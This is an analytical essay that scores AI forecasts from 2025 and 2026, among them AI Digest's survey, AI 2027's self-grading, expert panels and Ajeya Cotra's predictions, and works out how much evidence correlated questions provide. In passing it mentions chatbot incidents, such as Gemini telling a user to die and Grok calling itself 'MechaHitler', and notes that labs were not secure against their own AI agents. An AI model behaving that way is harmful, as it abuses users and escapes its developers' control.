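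Some of the organizers' colleagues did well. AI Futures Project reports that, of 413 ranked forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench and public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, because they expected faster progress than occurred. These ranks may overstate how well the organization's staff did, since they cover only those who agreed to be named. Eli Lifland, who works with all three, was in charge of resolving the questions and chose the scoring method. He kept his own name off the leaderboard, but an outside resolver would have been better.

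### How often the intervals contained the answer

Between 35% and 39% of respondents gave a valid 80% interval on each numerical question. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome. This looks like good calibration, but it is based on only seven outcomes.

The differences between questions are more informative. Coverage was 87% on SWE-bench Verified, even though the median forecast was 7 points too high, because most respondents' ranges included a result around 81%. Coverage was 58% on revenue, where the actual result fell outside many respondents' ranges. The 86% for OSWorld is less certain because Epoch AI published it before the score was corrected and may have calculated it from the earlier score of 66.3%.

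People who add an interval may also be more careful than those who don't, so the full group could have been less well calibrated than these figures suggest.

### Are models impressive sooner than they are useful?

Epoch AI compares these results with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, though revenue may be a counterexample.

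The benchmark results fit the first half of the remark. A group with mostly short timelines predicted a year of large gains, and that happened. But respondents with longer timelines predicted the benchmarks about as well, so the first group wasn't alone in expecting this pace.

The second half does badly if revenue is the measure of usefulness. Respondents who were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone else expected only about half the revenue the companies reached, and customers don't usually greatly increase their spending on a product they find useless. But some of the growth may have come from new customers trying AI out, which can raise revenue without the product becoming more useful to each customer.

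Public concern is a poor measure of how useful AI is, because people can worry about a technology they never use, or use one every day without thinking it a national problem. The benchmarks don't measure usefulness well either. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The survey didn't ask how much work people got done with AI. AI 2027 did predict this for AI researchers, and that prediction was one of its worst.

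### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind |
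| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) | Behind |
| 80% time horizon | Central trajectory of the authors' model | 1.04 times that pace | On pace |
| Growth in computing power | Several predictions | Close to most of them | Mostly on pace |
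| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising through 2025 | About the level AI 2027 had assumed at its start | Well behind |

The SWE-bench prediction started from a score of 72%, so models gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points by mid-2025. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark. OpenAI's valuation took about six months from the scenario's publication to reach a level that the scenario predicted it would reach in about two.

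The 80% in the grading averages revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, with valuation, which was behind. One of the graders explained this at Second Thoughts in reply to a commenter who had taken the figure as the score for revenue alone. By the time of that reply, revenue had moved further ahead.

The overall figure depends a good deal on how much weight computing power gets. If each prediction counts equally, computing power gets 47% of the weight, and the pace has a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, compared with 58% to 66% when averaging by category. If the seven predictions about computing power had averaged 100% of the predicted pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%. AI Futures Project preferred the category averages because its main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and because it can track progress in capability directly.

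That is a sensible reason, and the choice made the scenario look less accurate. But AI 2027 was a story with no scoring rule, so its authors had to choose the weights after the results were known.

The size of the largest training run may be an exception on computing power. The group's best guess is that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies disclose so little about training that this guess could easily be wrong.

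The speed-up of research is even harder to grade, because the authors had to estimate it themselves and outside evidence was thin and contradictory. A randomized trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if coding speed did double, research as a whole would speed up by much less. Still, this part of the grading supports the second half of Patel's remark better than anything in AI Digest's survey.

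### Judgement in the qualitative grades

AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 have no numbers, so its authors often had to decide how generously to read them when grading it. The scenario describes coding agents that take instructions through the workplace messaging services Slack and Teams. AI Futures Project did not find especially heavy use of agents through these services, but graded the passage "fairly accurate" because people were letting agents work more independently. A strict grader could have marked the detail wrong, or split the passage into two predictions and graded each separately.

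The authors had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they acknowledged that the real lead among the top US companies was more like zero to two months. They also called one correct prediction easy, because their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

AI 2027 predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behavior that users deliberately provoked, and the authors couldn't decide whether this incident counted, because users had only partly provoked it.

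A reader who commented on the grading raised further problems. The authors described a lead of up to two months without naming the leading company, and they gave themselves credit for predicting "frequent" model updates without having said how frequent. The reader had imagined daily or weekly retraining and would have given that prediction a B or B minus.

None of this suggests dishonesty, and anyone can recalculate the quantitative total from the predictions and grades in a public spreadsheet. But "most qualitative predictions are on pace" is the opinion of people who wrote the predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), which is also self-graded, advises readers to treat its partial successes with suspicion, and the same advice applies here. A stronger check would have been to ask several outsiders, including some with the gradual outlook, to grade the text against the evidence, and to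 publish how often they agreed.

### The August 2026 revision

AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them, and it used 75% as a working figure.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up. The group dropped its old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power. Dropping the SWE-bench prediction would tend to raise the average, while dropping predictions about computing power that were mostly on pace would tend to lower it. The group also began to estimate the research speed-up from public and internal models separately, and it left out the computing budget of China's largest AI company for lack of data. It would have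 needed to apply the same method to the same predictions on both dates to measure a change in pace.

The authors' biggest quantitative error was about public salience, the attention people pay to AI. Their chosen survey showed no rise, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. They may be right. The survey for 2025 had a similar problem, since its question counts only people who consider technology the country's single most important problem, and someone can become much more worried about AI while still putting the cost of living first. But a miss should stay on the record even if the forecaster chooses a better measure next time.

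The qualitative results for 2026 were also mixed. The authors judged their account of early 2026, which centers on the automation of coding, to be very accurate. They considered their account of mid-2026 less accurate because it has the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power, and they thought they would have heard if that had happened. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security the scenario describes, which is meant to stop criminal hackers and disloyal employees, because neither company was secure against its own AI agents.

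The grades had only a small effect on the group's forecasts. An "automated coder" is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. By the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved his median earlier by one month to account for the 75% figure, but most of his forecast came from the group's model of AI development.

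### Two early results from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, offers a comparison with people who were not recruited through a newsletter about AI. A survey in November and December 2025 asked the panel to forecast the best AI score by the end of 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

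The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, a reader commented that the hard section contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved problems and 14% means about two. When the survey opened, the best models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to the total that AI systems had solved.

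Luck could also have contributed to the result. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. The question counts the best score by any model on any of the benchmark's changing problem sets, so there are many chances for a lucky run, and the final answer can't fall below 33%. Pure luck is less likely because the Institute had also found, in a paper published in September 2025, that domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts that were too low on three older benchmarks. The experts' forecasts were probably too low here as well, but the size of their error is uncertain.

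The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon looked too low just as quickly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two. The METR chart that Naam reproduced shows the same model at about four hours, which would exceed all three.

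A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings in the eight months from the start of the survey to the end of the year, or one doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's estimate for 2019 to 2024. The median expert appears to have relied on this long-run trend, although more recent data suggested a doubling time of about four months. At that faster rate, the forecast would have been about 6 hours.

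The experts' longer forecast is even more cautious. They expected an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 3.1 hours, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027. An expert who answered 2030 must have expected growth to slow sharply, or doubted that METR would still be able to measure it.

The 2026 question remains open until 31 December. METR changed its tasks in November, so the organizers may have to decide which version counts.

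### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra placed third in the 2025 survey despite what she called a complete failure on revenue, because the median respondent did slightly worse on it. She also overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the mistake people usually expect from AI forecasters.

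In mid-January 2026 she published new forecasts, with 20th and 80th percentiles for some of them. The values in the last column are provisional.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | In January | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours | At least 16 hours (May) |
| Highest ECI score | 154 | | 169 | | 167 (September) |
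| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion | About $105 billion (August, without xAI) |

She later explained her time-horizon forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised that to 24 in case growth had sped up. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 convinced her that 24 hours was much too low, although the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

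METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May was only a lower bound, and the tasks METR added in November differ from those Cotra had when she made her forecast. She had expected the tasks to change and decided not to worry about it. She had also set her 80th percentile at a time horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, so she had allowed for an inconclusive result.

Her ECI forecast was nearly a straight extrapolation, since the top score had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. At the same rate, the top score would rise about five points to near 172 by the end of December. But it rises in jumps when companies release models, so her forecast of 169 may still be very close.

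Cotra seems to have made an arithmetical error in her revenue forecast. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold rise, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold rise would be about $152 billion. The August estimate of $105 billion comes from the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI found for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios gave an unconfirmed figure of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI in late September. Together these come to about $135 billion. If those reports are right, her median is again too low, although the result is well within her range.

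Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She defined this as the leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Other forecasters thought 10% seemed high, and she had some doubts too, but after the Opus 4.6 result she thought it was about right. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI.

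### Ten tasks, scored early

For her other forecasts, Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. Her interim scores as of 13 August are on Planned Obsolescence.

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Status | Harder task (about 20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
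| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass as a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

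The clearest success was in mathematics, where several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs that software could check. Cotra first counted the journal paper milestone as met, then reconsidered when several people told her that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write a paper themselves. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but her wording required a publishable paper "from scratch".

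The party is a stranger case because AI seems able to do each part of the job, yet she couldn't find anyone who had let it do all of it. An organizer who needed a public example would have to answer "no", but the answer might be "yes" if the question is what AI could do with enough money and preparation.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a simple count gives weaker support for this. Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten milestones would be reached by 31 December. By mid-August, 60% of the period had passed, so a steady rate would have produced three. Two had clearly been reached, one probably had and one arguably had, which is roughly on schedule. Her estimate relies more on how far ahead mathematics was than on the number of milestones reached.

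She did much of the scoring with the help of two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose assessments of the birthday party differed. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

AI Digest's second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds a type of question about how much AI speeds up people's work. The correct answers depend on where things stand on 31 December, so any grades before then are provisional too.

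## What a year of results can show about which outlook is right

Two forecasting contests have scored groups with different views of AI on the same questions, and neither produced a clear winner.

### Two contests between rival groups

Epoch AI compared respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. On the benchmarks related to AI research, the group expecting a later date did slightly better, with a median score of +0.088 against +0.023. That gap is tiny relative to the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and the difference in mean scores could easily be due to chance.

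The survey didn't detect a difference between the groups, but that doesn't prove they are equally good. It had less power to detect one than the number of respondents suggests, because the test counts each respondent as separate evidence even though they were all predicting the same five scores. If a company had released a much better programming model in December 2025, hundreds of results would have changed together.

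The two groups also differed less than the two outlooks do. Half of all respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four in five of the later group expected them by 2040. The comparison was mostly between people who expected an enormous change within about five years and people who expected it within fifteen.

The second contest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. A sample of educated members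 of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, so the questions could detect a large difference in skill.

The near-tie conceals errors in opposite directions.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% chance of the result | 9.3% | Above most forecasts |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | Above most forecasts |
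| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | Above most forecasts |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

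Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters were further off on AI, and the experts on climate technology. General optimism about technology among the experts would produce this pattern even if they had no special insight into AI. An organizer who wants to know why the fast side won a round of AI questions could add a few questions about batteries or carbon capture and see whether the same people overestimate progress there.

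The tournament also asked participants for the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. The institute compared these forecasts with participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about the years to 2025 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant.

This is weak evidence either way. The accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a link between accuracy on AI and a particular view of AI risk. Noise would also shrink any measured link. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already warned that tournaments suit such subjects badly because feedback is slow and the "proxies for long-run outcomes" are hard to find.

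The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### How many questions it takes

Forecasters can use the likelihood ratio to estimate how many questions they need. Suppose an observer starts at even odds between the outlooks and wants to reach 20 to 1. That takes ln 20, or about 3.0 nats of evidence. If the questions are independent and one of the two forecasts is right, dividing 3.0 by the expected nats of evidence per question gives the number needed.

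| Probabilities of "yes" | Expected nats per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 40% | 0.335 | 9 |
| 70% against 60% | 0.022 | 139 |
| 60% against 50% | 0.020 | 149 |

Bosse and colleagues use a case like the second row to explain why evaluating forecasters takes so many questions. Each question yields only one of its possible outcomes, so someone who said 60% when the true probability was 70% will look fine on most small samples.

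Nine questions are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 only on average. If the outlook that gives each "yes" an 80% chance is right, there is a 44% chance of at least eight "yes" answers, which would put the odds in its favor past 20 to 1. There is a 30% chance of exactly seven, which would give odds of about 14 to 1, and about a 9% chance of five or fewer, which would favor the wrong outlook. An organizer who wants a good chance of a clear result needs more questions, and with 15 of them the chance of reaching 20 to 1 is 84%.

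AI Digest's 2025 survey had ten questions that resolved. Those ten might have been enough to show which outlook was right if the two sides had differed by 40 points on every one. But few benchmark questions divide people that sharply, and the ten answers were not independent.

### Why twelve questions can count as two

The answers to AI forecasting questions are correlated for several reasons. A single new model can set records on five benchmarks on the same day and bring in customers the following month. Companies buy the same chips and quickly copy each other's methods, so an advance in training or a shortage of computing power affects them all. A pause at one large developer can hold back capabilities, releases and revenue at once. Epoch AI found that results on the survey's two less research-focused benchmarks, FrontierMath and OSWorld, were highly correlated with results on the other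 three. It suggests that all five may reflect the same underlying capability.

The cost of this overlap has a standard approximation. If n results are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of questions is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

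effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twelve questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent questions (12/6.5). If one outlook gives each event an 80% chance, the other gives it 40%, and the first is right, 12 independent questions would move an onlooker from even odds to about 56 to 1 in its favor on average. The correlated questions would move them only to about 1.9 to 1.

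Writing more questions of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.98 independent questions, and adding more can never raise that above 2, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. To get the equivalent of nine independent questions, an organizer needs a correlation below 1/9, or about 0.11, which is very low for questions about one industry in one year.

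For the tournament's four AI outcomes, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But three of the outcomes are tests of language models, and the fourth is a mathematics competition that similar models entered, so the results are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the four questions count as only 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. Even that calculation treats each group's typical probabilities as if one person had stated them all.

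The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes the same correlation between every pair of questions, and it describes the variance of an average rather than a likelihood ratio. Nobody knows the value of r for next year's questions. The exact method is to ask each side for its probability of each combination of answers, but this soon becomes impractical, since four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations and 12 have 4,096.

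For two or three important questions, it is worth the effort to forecast combinations of answers, because the two sides may disagree about how the answers are correlated. Suppose both sides give a 50% chance to a large rise in benchmark scores and a 50% chance to a large rise in software releases. Scoring the two questions separately wouldn't favor either side. But the fast side thinks there is an 80% chance that the two questions will have the same answer, while the gradual side thinks they are unrelated, so it says 50%. If there is a large rise in scores but not in releases, the fast side gave that combination a 10% chance and the gradual side 25%, which favors the gradual side by 2.5 to 1.

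### A year in which nothing happens

The automation of AI research would do more to settle the dispute than any other event. Suppose the fast outlook gives it a 10% chance this year and the gradual outlook gives it 1%. If it happens, the odds shift tenfold toward the fast outlook. If it doesn't, the odds on the fast outlook change by a factor of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so someone who gave that outlook a 50% chance of being right would lower it to 48%.

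Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, someone who said 1% will score only slightly better than she does. It would be wrong to say her prediction failed, because she gave this outcome a 90% chance.

Evidence from quiet years accumulates slowly. If the yearly probabilities stay the same, the chance of five quiet years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, under the fast outlook and 0.99⁵, or 95%, under the gradual outlook. The ratio is 0.62, which would lower a reader's belief in the fast outlook from 50% to 38%. At that rate, it would take 32 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the fast outlook.

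Assuming a constant probability understates how much five quiet years count against the fast outlook, because most people who hold it think the chance rises each year. If they give 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% in successive years, each assuming nothing has happened yet, the probability of five quiet years is 32%. The ratio falls to 0.34, and the onlooker ends up giving the fast outlook a probability of 25%.

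Forecasters can also lower their probabilities over time. One who starts at 10% and halves the figure every year loses little in the scoring, with a five-year ratio of 0.86. But by the fifth year this forecaster's probability is 0.6%, below the gradual side's 1%, so the score looks respectable only because the forecaster has abandoned the outlook. To test the outlook itself, an organizer should collect probabilities for all five years at the start and score those, even if people later change their minds.

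A year with no announcement that a company has automated its research is weaker evidence than knowing that no company has done so. If there is a 30% chance that the public would not find out by the closing date, a year with no announcement changes the odds by a factor of only 0.94.

A single year can count much more heavily against a bold forecast, such as Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year. If Anthropic meant a 60% chance and a doubter said 2%, the failure would multiply the odds of Anthropic's outlook against the doubter's by 0.41. Nine years without the event would have about the same effect on annual forecasts of 10% and 1%. Anthropic's wording leaves its probability unclear, though some statements, such as "we expect", sound like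 more than 50%.

A missed date would also be weaker evidence about the long run than the size of the miss suggests. The Redwood author, who is critical of Anthropic's forecast, also expects rapid progress. This critic thinks that by early 2027 AI may roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies, and that it will usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. A miss would therefore favor both the critic's view and the gradual outlook over Anthropic's, but it would not favor the gradual outlook over the critic's view.

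### Three claims that a good record might support

Someone who does well on a year's questions may claim to be a good forecaster, to have a good method, or to hold the right view of the future. These claims need different evidence.

Showing that a person forecasts well requires many questions on varied subjects and a comparison with rivals who had the same information. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, so a single successful forecaster is usually a worse guide than the group.

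In the tournament, even the combined forecasts failed to beat the rule that extended the trend. But forecasters on both sides can use that rule, so evidence that it is sound doesn't show which outlook is right. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months for another year, that supports a forecaster who used a four-month doubling time, whatever they believe about 2035.

Whether a long-run outlook is right depends on what it adds to the current trend. The fast outlook adds that the trend will steepen once AI does much of the research. The gradual outlook adds that there will be a long delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability affecting the economy. To check whether a result bears on either claim, a forecaster can ask whether a careful person with the opposite outlook would have predicted the same number. If so, the result may show skill or a good method, but it is not evidence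 for the outlook.

In 2021, four years before AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay called "What 2026 looks like". AI as Normal Technology calls his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but reports that his predictions about its effects on society were, overall, wrong even about the direction, which he conceded. His accurate predictions support his judgment of the technology, but the two outlooks disagree most about its effects on society.

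METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, comes closer to testing what the fast outlook adds. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR used a company index that, like the ECI, combines many tests into one score. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

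A break in the trend fits the fast outlook only if AI caused it. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI, but stressed how uncertain this was. It concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable results, so someone with the gradual outlook can accept the whole measurement and still expect the economic effects to take decades.

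### How the fast outlook absorbs a miss

Predicting a benchmark score from an outlook requires extra assumptions, so when a prediction fails, people can put most of the blame on those assumptions rather than on the outlook.

Suppose a forecaster with the fast outlook is 60% sure that current training methods suit programming especially well. The forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of passing some programming threshold this year if they do and a 30% chance if they don't, for an overall forecast of 66%. If AI misses the threshold, the forecaster's confidence in the assumption about training methods should fall from 60% to 18%. If a forecaster with the gradual outlook had given a 40% chance of passing, the odds favoring the fast outlook over the gradual one should be multiplied by 0.34/0.60, or about 0.57, which is a smaller drop. It is therefore reasonable for the first forecaster to blame the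 assumption, as long as they also lower their confidence in the fast outlook.

AI Futures Project has published enough of its revisions to the AI 2027 forecasts for others to see how it handled this. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says newspapers wrongly compared the scenario's most likely year with later medians, or confused one author's numbers with another's. The milestones are just as easy to confuse. The automated coder milestone concerns only programming. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. AGI, in these forecasts, means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

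| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | AGI | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
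| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

A forecast date can keep receding even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. If someone thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, their median is always about six and a half years away, so each year without the event pushes it back by a year. This would explain about nine months of the change in Kokotajlo's AGI median between April 2025 and January 2026. The median moved by about two and a half years, so he had changed his mind. In November 2025 he explained that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

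The longer record also doesn't fit the common complaint that AGI is always a fixed distance away. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020. From late 2020 to January 2026 it stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, while the remaining time shrank from about ten years to five. The late 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI, so the series isn't perfectly consistent.

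In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier for several reasons, including new results from METR and a faster estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from about three years of human work to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The new requirement may well be a better estimate, but changing it makes the forecasting model harder to test, because the same AI model changed both the measured time horizon and the required one.

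The November revision was larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reason in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. In the group's earlier grading, this contribution had been one of the predictions furthest behind. Some of the reversal reflects real events in 2026, but some comes from access to data that outsiders hadn't seen. A forecaster's record on a poorly measured quantity can reverse when someone measures it better.

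thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, asks why one report changed so many minds, and what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Probability theory gives this complaint some force, because a forecast should already include the evidence its author expects to see. Suppose that in August someone saw a 30% chance of a report this dramatic. They would give a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 after such a report, and 20% otherwise. Their forecast in August should have been 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20%, or 35%. The jump from 35% to 70% is legitimate, but only because they had thought the report unlikely. Lifland and colleagues do call this level of acceleration very unexpected. thezvi read the same report and put the chance for 2027 a little under 50%.

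All of these revisions stayed well within the fast outlook. AI 2027's takeoff begins 21 months after its publication, and the fast outlook allows about a decade. If progress runs at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, the takeoff still starts within ten years at any fraction above 21/120, or about 18%. So the 65% and 75% that the authors calculated in 2026 were both compatible with the outlook, and 40% would have been too. The pace figures help estimate when the scenario's events would happen, but they can't refute the outlook unless they stay extremely low for several years.

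Early in 2026, AI Futures Project guessed that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of the year about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty, the project replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if progress looked slower, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

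Since August the group has also made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This usefully separates a prediction about technology from a prediction about politics, but it also makes a failed forecast easier to excuse. OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026, and if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the group could argue that similar pauses that year had broken the condition. The forecast needs a rule, written now, for how long a pause must last and how many companies must join it to void the forecast.

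### What would count against the gradual outlook

In the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys AGI within the next decade. This commitment is clear but of little use to a one-year forecaster, because both sides thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

Otherwise, it would be hard for a year of results to count against the gradual outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. They describe the core of their thesis as a causal account of how technology affects society, rather than any particular effect, and acknowledge that many readers find it almost tautological. Evidence can't refute a claim that is nearly true by definition or add much support for it, so if AI's effects are small next year,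 people with the gradual outlook shouldn't count that as a great success.

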